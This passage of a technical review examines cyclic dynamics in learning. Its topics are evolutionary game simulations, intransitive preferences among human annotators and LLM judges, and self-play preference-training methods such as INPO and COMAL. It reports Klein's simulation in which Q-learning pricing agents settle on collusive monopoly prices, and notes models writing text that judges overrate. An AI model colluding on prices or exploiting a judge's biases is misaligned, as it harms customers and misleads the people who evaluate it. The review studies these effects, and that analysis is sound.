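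The outcome also depends on which changes mutation can make. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared two kinds of mutation under the same payoffs, using the eight deterministic strategies that react only to the opponent's last move. Each strategy specifies whether to cooperate at the start, after the opponent cooperates and after the opponent defects. When a mutation could turn any strategy into any other, tit-for-tat was the most common over a wide range of conditions. When a mutation could change only one of the three choices at a time, that range shrank sharply and there was less cooperation. A constant defector needs two such changes to become a tit-for-tat player, while a tit-for-tat player needs only one to become an unconditional cooperator.

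### Prices that fall step by step and jump back

Learning algorithms can also produce cycles in markets. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers of the same product who take turns setting a price between 0 and 1. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, and the sellers split them if their prices are equal. Each seller uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given the competitor's current price. The sellers pick prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate, and by the end they almost always do.

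Klein ran this simulation 1,000 times, for up to 500,000 periods each. With seven possible prices, 667 runs ended in an equilibrium with a fixed price above the competitive level. In 241 of these, the sellers charged the monopoly price of 0.5, which maximises their joint profit. When Klein forced one seller to undercut in those 241 runs, the resulting price war cost that seller more than it had gained by undercutting, and prices returned to 0.5 within a few periods. In most of the other 333 runs, prices fell step by step and then jumped back up.

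With 25 possible prices, almost no runs reached an equilibrium, and price cycles became the typical outcome. One reason may be that smaller price steps make undercutting more profitable. At the monopoly price, each seller earns 0.125 per period. A seller that goes one step lower earns 0.222 if there are seven prices, but 0.248 if there are 25. The larger table is also harder to learn, since it has 625 entries instead of 49 and a seller updates only one at a time. Average profits still stayed above the competitive level during the cycles.

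These are cycles in behaviour rather than in training. By the end of training, each seller follows a practically fixed rule, and together these rules make prices rise and fall. Someone who saw only the prices might think the sellers were still learning. A seller's fixed rule also isn't necessarily its best response. In the cycles, the same seller always raises its price first and the other profits by waiting. The first seller could usually do better with a different rule, but it keeps the one it has because it has stopped experimenting.

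Klein presents the simulation as a proof of concept, not a description of real pricing software. *Artificial Collusion* makes a stronger objection, that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals. If prices changed once an hour, 500,000 periods would take 57 years.

### Populations of language models

Evidence on language models is still limited. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a preliminary study, agents played ten rounds of the diner's dilemma, where people split a restaurant bill and each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Each agent started with an assigned strategy for cooperating and punishing, and could imitate agents that did better. Reluctant cooperation spread at first, but by the tenth round two other cooperative strategies coexisted and the population had not converged. When punishment cost more, all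 agents adopted the same cooperative strategy.

Cooperation didn't collapse, but ten rounds are too few to rule out a cycle. García and van Veelen mention a 1993 simulation in which cooperation emerged within at most 1,000 generations, too few to check whether it would later collapse. Lindgren's simulation ran for up to 90,000 generations. The language models in the 2025 study followed their assigned strategies with 100 per cent accuracy, so the outcome mostly reflects the payoffs and the imitation rule. It provides little evidence of how the models would behave if they chose their own strategies.

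An experiment's method can also rule out some cycles. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the replicator equation to calculate how three types of language-model agent would spread from equal shares. Toupo and colleagues cite a theorem that this equation has no limit cycles with three strategies unless there is mutation, so the calculation can't show the kind of cycle that mutation produced in their model. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to including mutation. In one of its seven tournaments between classic strategies and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a randomly acting player rejoined the population in every phase to keep the population from settling.

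Game length also varies between tournaments. In some, each round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, and in one the chance is 75 per cent. With the payoffs in the first table, a player that always defects would average 1.4 per round against tit-for-tat in the longer games and 4 in the shorter ones, while two tit-for-tat players would each earn 3 per round at either length. The same cooperative model could therefore do well in a tournament with longer games and do badly in the one with shorter games.

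For the same reason, a high rate of cooperation doesn't show that a model's cooperativeness is stable. If no one makes mistakes, everyone cooperates in every round, whether the group is made up of tit-for-tat players or unconditional cooperators. But a single defector would do badly among tit-for-tat players and take over a group of unconditional cooperators. To tell the two groups apart, researchers have to introduce defectors, much as Klein forced a seller to undercut. They also have to repeat the test after further training, because a model can drift from one strategy to the other without changing how it treats cooperative partners.

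## Are the preferences that models are trained on cyclic?

In preference training, three people with perfectly consistent tastes are enough to create a game of rock-paper-scissors. Suppose three annotators rank the same three responses to a prompt:

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, and together they form a Condorcet cycle. No individual annotator has cyclic preferences, so the cycle comes from combining their votes.

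No reward model that gives each response one score can represent these majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If the training data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, a Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. The error is larger if the data contain no comparisons of A and C. The model then multiplies the odds from the other two pairs, 2 to 1 each, to get 4 to 1, and predicts that 80 per cent of annotators prefer A to C, when only 33 per cent do.

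*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that a Condorcet cycle can make repeated preference training oscillate. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such cycles are, which is hard to measure. A cycle in preference data can come from combining the preferences of people who disagree, from a single judge whose choices are circular, or from chance in a small sample.

### When one score per response is enough

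Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no exact ties, a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. A reward model represents these preferences if, for every pair of responses, it gives a higher score to the one the majority prefers. When there is no cycle, each response's score can be the number of other responses it beats.

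You only need to check groups of three to find out whether there are cycles of any length. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

Like Elo, the Bradley-Terry model assumes more than an absence of cycles, because it also assumes that the difference between two options' scores determines the size of the majority preferring one to the other. A poor fit therefore doesn't prove that preferences are cyclic.

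Cycles also matter less if there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response in a head-to-head majority vote. The three annotators in the table have none, because for every response there is another that two of the three prefer. But in one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 per cent of the vote. If a model always gives the fourth response, it doesn't matter how the other three compare with each other.

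### How likely are cycles in theory?

Liu and colleagues then calculated how likely cycles are when annotators rank responses at random. In their version of the Luce model, each response has a weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses, and so on in the same way. With at least three annotators and weights that stay within fixed limits, the chance of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero, roughly like 1/√n with three annotators and n responses, and at a rate closer to 1/n with larger odd numbers of annotators.

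The first result is easy to explain when all weights are equal. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. If a longer list of responses is divided into separate groups of three, each group has its own 5.6 per cent chance of containing a cycle. The chance of a cycle somewhere in the list is therefore at least 43 per cent with 30 responses and over 99 per cent with 300.

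But the theorem only concerns whether the list contains at least one cycle. On average, 5.6 per cent of all groups of three responses form a cycle, however long the list is. That share drops quickly when annotators agree about quality. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, two-thirds of annotators prefer each response to the next one down, and a panel of three annotators produces a cycle 2.5 per cent of the time. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, 91 per cent prefer each response to the next, and a cycle occurs about once in 14,000 panels.

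The theorem still applies when responses differ greatly in quality. The weights have fixed limits, so a long enough list always contains many responses that are about equally good. This is realistic for language models, which can phrase a good answer in countless ways. But a cycle among near-identical answers would make little difference to users.

The model also assumes that annotators share only the weights and otherwise draw their rankings independently. Real tastes are correlated in other ways, which can make cycles impossible or certain. Suppose annotators differ only in their ideal answer length, and each prefers whichever answer is closer to it. With an odd number of annotators, the majority always agrees with the annotator whose ideal is in the middle. That annotator's preferences are transitive, so there is no cycle. If the annotators instead form three equal groups with the rankings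 in the table, there is always a cycle. The theorem doesn't show which case is closer to real preference data.

### What human preference data show

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of professional designers' preferences, provides unusually direct counts of cyclic preferences. Two panels of five designers compared images from four AI image generators. For every prompt, each designer compared all six pairs of images on one criterion, such as typography or colour harmony. The nine criteria had 80 prompts each, which makes 3,600 sets of six choices.

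Zhu and colleagues found that no individual designer made circular choices. If the designers had chosen by coin toss, 62.5 per cent of the sets would have contained a cycle. The result looks like strong evidence that the designers were consistent, although the procedure may have helped, because they continued choosing "until their ranking was settled". Some other datasets can't show individual cycles. The labellers for InstructGPT, for example, ranked whole lists of responses, and a ranking is transitive by definition.

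The five designers' majority votes formed cycles on 84 of 720 prompts overall, or about 12 per cent, and on 6 to 15 per cent depending on the criterion. Random rankings would produce cycles on 21 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also drew samples of the same size, with four items and five people, from three other datasets. They found cycles in 11 per cent of samples for types of sushi, 15 per cent for films and 6 per cent for photo-style AI images.

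They conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking with individual noise, reasoning that competing groups would have raised the rate of cycles above the random level. This reasoning is convincing only for groups whose tastes form a cycle, like the three annotators. Two opposing groups can't produce a cycle, however strongly they disagree, because the larger one wins every vote. A low rate of cycles therefore doesn't show that the designers have similar tastes.

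Panels of five are also too small to show whether the wider population has a cycle. In the example with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the population's majorities are transitive, but 2.5 per cent of panels of three still show a cycle. Small panels can also miss a real cycle. If a large population consisted of equal groups with the three rankings in the table, only 37 per cent of random panels of five would show the cycle. Confirming a cycle in which each majority has two-thirds support would take about 32 annotators per pair, enough to put each majority two standard errors from a tie. The training part of HPSv2, the collection behind the AI images above, has one annotator per comparison.

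### Can one person's preferences be circular?

A person who compares options on several criteria can make circular choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) cites Amos Tversky's 1969 paper on intransitive preferences for this explanation. Suppose someone picks the more accurate of two answers but, if the difference is too small to notice, picks the shorter one. A is short, B is longer and slightly more accurate, and C is longer and slightly more accurate than B. The person doesn't notice the difference in accuracy between A and B or between B and C, so they prefer A to B and B to C. But the difference between A and C is large enough to notice, so they prefer C to A.

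Combining several criteria by vote can also produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters on which of two language models was better. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a large exam-style test. But it searched all 20 ways to pick three of the six measures, combined with many groups of three models, so finding at least one cycle was easy. The result also doesn't show how often people choose by weighing criteria this way.

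### How consistent are AI judges?

Language models now do much of the judging, and researchers have tested them for cycles far more often than people. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare responses to instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard set of tests. The judge gave the probability that one response was better than another. Xu and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because AI judges often favour whichever response comes first (or second). They then counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among three models' responses weren't transitive:

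| Strength of the three models that wrote the responses | Judge: GPT-4-Turbo | Judge: GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| First two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

The stronger judge was less consistent when the models were similar, while the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was inconsistent throughout. GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than chance, since a judge that chose at random within each pair would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts depended on the order of the responses. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) also concludes from earlier studies that weaker judges are less transitive.

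A judge's bias towards one position can create a cycle by itself. A judge that always picks the first response will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaging over both orders reduced the non-transitive cases by 17 to 44 per cent compared with choosing an order at random. Some remained even on instructions where changing the order didn't reverse any of its verdicts, so position wasn't the only cause.

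The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues combined all the instructions, and no three of the 20 models they compared had overall win rates that formed a cycle. Smaller mismatches with the Bradley-Terry model remained. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, rated its own answers level with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. Bradley-Terry would therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo also beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 72. The lack of overall cycles is reassuring for leaderboards, but less so for training, because a policy responds to each prompt separately and can cycle on one prompt even if the preferences are transitive on average.

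### Most violations involve ties

Some studies report much higher rates because they measure something else. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 68 per cent non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max, a strong model from Alibaba. This is the share of responses that belong to a group in which a chain of wins and ties leads from any response to any other. The study counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the responses.

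By this definition, a single tie can put every response in the tangle. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that it ties the best with the worst, which is one pair out of 21. You can go from the best down to the worst one step at a time and use the tie to get back to the top, so the measure is 100 per cent.

Yu and colleagues also trained smaller judges on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. Removing the verdicts that conflicted with a consistent ranking, about a fifth of the data, lowered the share of tangled responses from 64 to 50 per cent but raised agreement with human annotators only from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to have had little effect on how well the judges matched people's choices.

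Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, counted strict cycles and ties separately. They had six small models from OpenAI, Mistral and Google compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, showing them every pair in both orders. A verdict that changed with the order again counted as a tie. The share of strict cycles, in which three clear verdicts form a circle, was 0.0 per cent for every judge on both collections.

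Violations involving ties made up 4 to 29 per cent of all groups of three. In most of them, the judge couldn't separate A from B or B from C, but could separate A from C. A judge with one fixed scale would do the same if it couldn't detect small differences. The least consistent judge, Gemma 3 4B, gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22 per cent of the pairs of school texts and 34 per cent of the pairs of essays. Even so, its ranking matched the human one about as well as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on nearly 80 per cent of pairs.

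This is good evidence that simple counts of violations exaggerate how circular AI judges' verdicts are. It is weaker evidence about chatbot training, because the texts differed along a fairly clear scale, while people may judge a chatbot's answers on accuracy, tone and length at once. Treating unstable verdicts as ties could also hide weak cycles among responses of similar quality.

### Cycles inside a single model

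Chawla and colleagues found circular preferences that noise doesn't explain. They repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between items from lists of 50, judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people or which isotope had the longer half-life. They used four wordings, presented the items in both orders and labelled them randomly.

Chawla and colleagues use a stricter test than looking for cycles. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70 per cent of the time and B to C 60 per cent of the time. If it has one score per item and adds independent noise of the same kind to each, it must prefer A to C at least 70 per cent of the time. Preferring A to C only 65 per cent of the time would violate this rule without forming a cycle. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the models violated the rule more than such noise could explain. The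 violations remained when the wording and order were held fixed.

Some of these violations were complete cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it also strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model acts as if it held several consistent rankings and picked one at random for each answer. Its overall preferences could then be circular for the same reason as those of the three annotators. On held-out data, a mixture of up to five rankings usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But for some models and tasks, the best fit used one ranking, even though the test had found violations there too. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge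 that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated between comparisons.

A model that produces several rankings doesn't necessarily have several sets of values, either. For example, confusion about a fact led DeepSeek-R1 14B to place Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one.

The same method found three rankings in people's answers to the moral dilemmas, with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent. The largest favours children and pregnant women, and the second favours people of high status, such as doctors and executives. If 59 per cent of people always followed the first ranking, they would win every majority vote, so there would be no Condorcet cycle. A cycle could appear only on pairs where that group was divided.

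A cycle affects training in much the same way whether it comes from several annotators or from several rankings inside one AI judge. In both cases, the policy learns from the average preference, and if that average is circular, one score per response can't represent it. Cycles caused by chance, however, should disappear as developers collect more comparisons of the same responses.

### How much does a cyclic reward model gain?

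If real preference data contain many cycles, a reward model that can represent them should make better predictions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, built one, called the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. It gives each response a score r and a vector v, and predicts the preference between responses i and j from

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + c(v(i), v(j)).

The first two terms are the Bradley-Terry model. The last term is cyclic, and its strength depends on the prompt. In its smallest version, it has the same form as the disc game. This structure follows the split into transitive and cyclic parts that Balduzzi and colleagues proved for games.

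The hybrid model's score is useful even when preferences form a cycle. In the disc game, three players that form a cycle surround the centre, so no fourth player can beat all of them. A preference model with only a two-dimensional cyclic part therefore can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, but the hybrid model can do so by giving that response a high score.

Huang and colleagues trained their model and two alternatives on about 80,000 preference pairs, then tested them on RewardBench 2, where a reward model mostly has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives the average accuracy over six subject areas, using the best version of each method:

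| Language model used | Bradley-Terry | Cyclic part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid leads the better alternative by 1.23 percentage points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. These gains are small, and they may not come from cycles. If one response is better than the other three, a model can pick it by giving each response a single score, without a cyclic part.

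Huang and colleagues point to results in the Ties category, where several answers are equally valid, as evidence that their model handles complex preferences better. With Llama, its accuracy there was 74.51 per cent, against 73.53 for both alternatives, a difference of one question out of 102. Changes to the design had effects of similar size. In a larger version of the Llama model, removing the limit on vector length raised the average from 70.67 to 71.25 per cent.

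Huang and colleagues' direct test of cycles used artificial data. They took responses already rated on several criteria and constructed preferences in which three responses formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The hybrid learned these preferences faster and more accurately than the purely cyclic model. This shows that the hybrid can represent cycles when they exist, but not that annotators produce them.

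The cyclic part may not have been purely cyclic. For each response, it should average zero over all opponents, which requires the vectors to average zero. In one of the trained Gemma models, the vectors averaged about (0.13, −0.51). By the disc game's formula, a response with vector (v₁, v₂) then gets an average bonus of −0.51v₁ − 0.13v₂. This bonus depends only on the response itself, so it works as a second score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may capture some transitive preferences, so even the small gain on RewardBench 2 can't be used to measure how cyclic the training data were.

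## Does preference training by self-play converge?

Preference training by self-play can converge, but the simplest methods cycle when the judge's preferences are cyclic. Other update rules provably converge even then. In experiments on language models, some of these rules produced well-liked models, but the experiments barely test whether the rules stop cycles, because the judge in the main ones had no cyclic preferences.

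The theory starts from the preference game, in which two players see the same prompt and each offers a response. Each player's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its response to the other's. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced this way of training language models. Developers train a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the winner, instead of RLHF's reward model, and then look for a Nash equilibrium of the game. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the method can use data from annotators whose combined preferences are cyclic, but that a game is harder to solve than a maximisation problem. They cite an early test on text summarisation in which a model trained this way won 59.8 per cent of comparisons against one trained by RLHF.

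The equilibrium is attractive because it wins at least half the time against any rival. The game is symmetric, so it has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy π*. Any policy wins exactly half of its comparisons against a copy of itself, and neither player can gain by switching from π*, so no rival wins more than half against it. If there is a Condorcet winner, π* always gives it, and otherwise π* has to randomise.

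This guarantee is only as good as the judge. It covers only rivals whose responses the starting model could have produced, and it holds only on average across prompts.

### Three responses that beat each other in a circle

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, tested several training methods on a game with one prompt and three possible responses. The judge prefers b to a with probability 0.9, c to b with probability 0.9, and a to c with probability 0.8. If the opponent gives the three responses with probabilities a, b and c, their win rates are

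response a: 0.5 − 0.4b + 0.3c
response b: 0.5 + 0.4a − 0.4c
response c: 0.5 − 0.3a + 0.4b.

At an equilibrium that uses all three responses, each must win exactly half the time, since otherwise a player would gain by giving the best one more often. The second line then requires a = c, and the third requires b = ¾a. Since the probabilities add up to one, the equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11).

Suppose a model starts by giving the three responses equal probability. Against this policy, response a wins 46.7 per cent of comparisons, b wins 50 per cent and c wins 53.3 per cent, so the first update favours c. As c becomes common, a does better, because it beats c 80 per cent of the time. Once a is common, b does better, and once b is common, c does better again.

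### How each method updates the policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy without a reward model. It uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, and raises the odds of the preferred one relative to a reference policy. Iterative DPO repeats this in rounds, with new pairs from the latest policy. In the three-response game, it jumped between policies that each gave one response nearly every time. Liu and colleagues suggest this happens because each round ends close to a single response, the next round's comparisons then favour another, and so on around the circle.

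DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, but a variant called IPO doesn't. For each pair, IPO tries to raise the log-odds of the winner over the loser by a fixed amount, η/2. If y beats y′ in only 60 per cent of comparisons, some pairs push one way and some the other, and they partly cancel. Averaged over all pairs, the best fit is

π_new(y) ∝ π(y)·exp( η·P(y ≻ π) ),

where P(y ≻ π) is the win rate of response y against the current policy and ∝ means "proportional to". This is the multiplicative weights rule. Iterative IPO therefore runs multiplicative weights in self-play.

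Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) gets almost the same update in another way. It estimates each response's win rate from samples, then fits log(π_new(y)/π(y)) to η × (estimated win rate − 1/2). Zhang, Yu and colleagues calculate in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* that estimating the win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 comparisons per response.

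Iterative IPO and SPPO both cycled and moved away from the equilibrium, as the theory of multiplicative weights predicts. At the step size Liu and colleagues used, η = 0.3, a cycle close to the equilibrium takes about 100 updates and ends roughly a fifth farther from the equilibrium than it began.

Nash-MD, the method from the 2023 paper, adds a pull towards a fixed reference policy. It first mixes the current policy with the reference, then takes a multiplicative weights step against that mixture:

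π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)
π_new(y) ∝ π_mix(y)·exp( η·P(y ≻ π_mix) ).

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves last-iterate convergence to the equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty of weight τ. Sampling from the mixture is difficult because its probabilities depend on a sum over every possible response. Implementations have to approximate it, and Zhang and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the guarantee still holds under the approximation.

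INPO, from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), avoids this problem. It keeps the pull towards the reference but measures win rates, P(y ≻ π), against the current policy, which is easy to sample from. Its last iterate converges to the penalised game's equilibrium, with the distance shrinking at the rate 1/T.

That equilibrium isn't the one with the 50 per cent guarantee, though. It satisfies

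π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp( P(y ≻ π)/τ ),

so it always leans towards the reference. Liu and colleagues used τ = 0.1 and a reference of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Solving the equation for these values gives about (0.275, 0.280, 0.445), against which a rival that always answers c wins 52.9 per cent of the time. In their run, INPO settled and stopped improving, with a constant gap to the true equilibrium.

COMAL removes this error by moving the reference, as DeepNash did in Stratego. It runs a method such as INPO until the penalised game is roughly solved, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. The table shows what happens in the three-response game if each stage is solved exactly:

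| Policy | a | b | c | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 64.0% |
| After stage 1 | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.445 | 52.9% |
| After stage 2 | 0.359 | 0.239 | 0.402 | 52.5% |
| After stage 3 | 0.380 | 0.258 | 0.362 | 50.7% |
| Equilibrium | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.364 | 50.0% |

The best rival's win rate hardly changes in the second stage, but the KL divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.122 to 0.021, then 0.004, then 0.001. Liu and colleagues proved that this divergence never rises and that the policies converge to an equilibrium of the original game. They also proved that the policies still converge when each stage is solved only approximately, as long as each stage makes sufficient progress. In their own run, each of the 200 stages had only 25 updates, and COMAL was the only method that reached the equilibrium.

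The proof assumes an equilibrium that gives some probability to every response the starting model can produce. The three-response game has such an equilibrium. For a language model, the equilibrium would have to give some probability to even the worst answers the model could write.

### Eighteen rounds on language models

Liu and colleagues then trained two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, for 18 rounds, whereas earlier work on INPO had stopped after three rounds. They split a set of instructions into six parts of 10,000 and used one part per round, so each run went through the whole set three times. In each round, the current model wrote five responses to every instruction, and the judge picked the best and worst as a training pair. COMAL was INPO with a new reference model after every six rounds.

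On Llama, both iterative IPO and INPO collapsed in the seventh round. They had done best with a weak penalty (η = 500, so that 1/η is 0.002), and training became stable only when the researchers raised 1/η to about 0.1. That also limited how good the models became. On Qwen, training was stable with the weak penalty throughout. The table gives COMAL's win rate after 18 rounds against each alternative:

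| COMAL's opponent | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| DPO, one pass through the data | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| IPO, one pass through the data | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Iterative IPO, best version | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| INPO, best version | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| Iterative IPO, stronger penalty, 18 rounds | 63.0% | |
| INPO, stronger penalty, 18 rounds | 86.1% | |

COMAL beat every alternative tested, which is consistent with equilibrium, since a policy at equilibrium should win at least half the time against any other policy. But the test included only a handful of policies, and none was trained specifically to beat COMAL.

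A model can also get worse because it overfits or learns to write odd text that the judge overrates, so a drop in win rate doesn't prove cycling. Liu and colleagues suspect that Llama was fragile because its developers had already trained it extensively on preferences. The seventh round was also the first to reuse old instructions. A cross-play matrix of the saved versions would have shown whether old behaviour came back.

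The judge's preferences could not have caused a cycle, because they were transitive. The judge averaged the predictions of two Bradley-Terry reward models to imitate annotators with different tastes. Each model predicts the probability that response y is preferred to y′ from its score for y minus its score for y′, which is d₁ for the first model and d₂ for the second. This probability is the same S-shaped function of the difference for both models, symmetric around one half. The average is therefore above one half exactly when d₁ + d₂ is positive, so the judge always prefers the response with the higher total score. With three reward models, cycles would have been possible.

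Every prompt then has a best response, and the equilibrium is to give it every time. Multiplicative weights converges in such a game if its steps are small enough, so even iterative IPO should converge in theory. The theorem for COMAL doesn't apply, because the equilibrium gives almost every response zero probability. Only the limits of the network itself could still cause a cycle. If a model can't give the best response to every prompt at once, three versions with different strengths could each beat the next in a circle when compared across all prompts.

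An increase in 1/η may also be a simpler explanation for COMAL's stability on Llama. The researchers raised it from 0.002 to 0.1 after round six, when they changed COMAL's reference. They didn't report an INPO run with the same increase at that point but the old reference. The comparison on Qwen is cleaner because 1/η stayed at 0.002 for every method. COMAL's advantage was smaller there.

Liu and colleagues deliberately used the same judge to supply the training pairs and score the final models, to check how well each method optimises the preferences it trains on. Those scores don't show that people would prefer the results. When GPT-4 judged the models instead, COMAL lost most of its lead. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, COMAL on Llama scored 53.5 per cent, INPO 51.6 and iterative IPO 50.6, but on Arena-Hard, iterative IPO led COMAL by 43.8 to 41.3. On Qwen, iterative IPO was slightly ahead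 on both. Both benchmarks compare a model with a fixed opponent, and COMAL doesn't optimise for that. Even with the original judge, COMAL on Llama beat the starting model less often than iterative IPO did (90.4 against 94.2 per cent), although it beat iterative IPO head to head.

Liu and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, which allowed a longer run of up to 42 rounds. Their judge compares two responses directly and could therefore have cyclic preferences. Iterative IPO improved fastest at first but soon fell behind while its answers grew rapidly longer, which looks more like drift than a cycle. INPO began to decline after five passes through the data, while COMAL kept improving until the sixth. COMAL's best version beat INPO's best by only 51.3 to 48.7 per cent, but its final version won 56.8 per cent of comparisons with INPO's final version, so COMAL helped mainly by preventing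 decline.

### Other ways to reach an equilibrium

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO) uses nearly the same idea as COMAL. Each update penalises KL divergence from both the previous policy and a reference policy called the magnet. For a fixed magnet with weight α, the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per update if the step size η is small enough. Developers can't easily tell when a language model has reached that equilibrium, so in practice they move the magnet to the current policy after a fixed number of updates. Liu and colleagues object that MPO's main convergence theorems require an exact solution at each stage, although the MPO paper also includes an extension to approximate solutions.

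Optimistic methods need no penalty in the game. ONPO, from Zhang and colleagues, uses the last round's win rates to predict this round's. It updates the policy using that prediction, collects new comparisons, then corrects the update, so each round requires fitting two policies. Over T rounds, its average policy approaches equilibrium at the rate 1/T, and its current policy converges at a linear rate if the equilibrium is unique. In relative terms, ONPO scored 21.2 per cent higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than the strongest alternative with one base model and 9.9 per cent higher with another.

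However, the theory guarantees little for runs that short. After T rounds, the duality gap of ONPO's average policy is at most 4√D/T, where D measures how far any policy can be from the starting one. The duality gap is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate exceeds one half, so it can never be more than 1. With three equally likely responses, D is log 3, so the bound after three rounds is 1.4 and guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing that no rival wins more than 52.5 per cent takes 84 rounds. For a language model, the same guarantee would take more rounds because D is far larger.

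Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, proved a stronger result for optimistic multiplicative weights. Its current policy converges at a linear rate even if there are many equilibria, as long as at least one gives every response a nonzero probability. Each update takes a single gradient step, whereas COMAL, MPO and ONPO must solve an inner training problem. But the fast convergence starts only after an initial phase in which the policy may oscillate. The bound on the length of that phase grows with the sixth power of 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. If ε is ten times smaller, the bound is a million times larger. In the three-response game ε is 3/11, but among all the answers a language model might write, it would be tiny. Chen and colleagues tested the method on small games and neural policies,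 and describe applying it to language models as a future possibility.

These proofs assume that each response's win rate is known, but in practice the learner can estimate it only for responses it samples. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed a game in which INPO almost certainly stays far from equilibrium until it has drawn on the order of e^(1/(4β)) samples, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. That is about 12 at β = 0.1, but more than 10^43 at β = 0.0025, a value they used for language models. This worst case can arise when the starting model almost never produces an important response, because the policy can't learn to give a response it never samples.

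The proposed remedy, ENPO, trains a second policy to look for responses that the first has learned little about, and adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. It doesn't need exponentially many samples. The proof assumes a finite set of policies that contains nearly every ideal update, and the algorithm's batch size grows with the cube of the round number. The guarantee covers the average policy or the best one, but not the final one.

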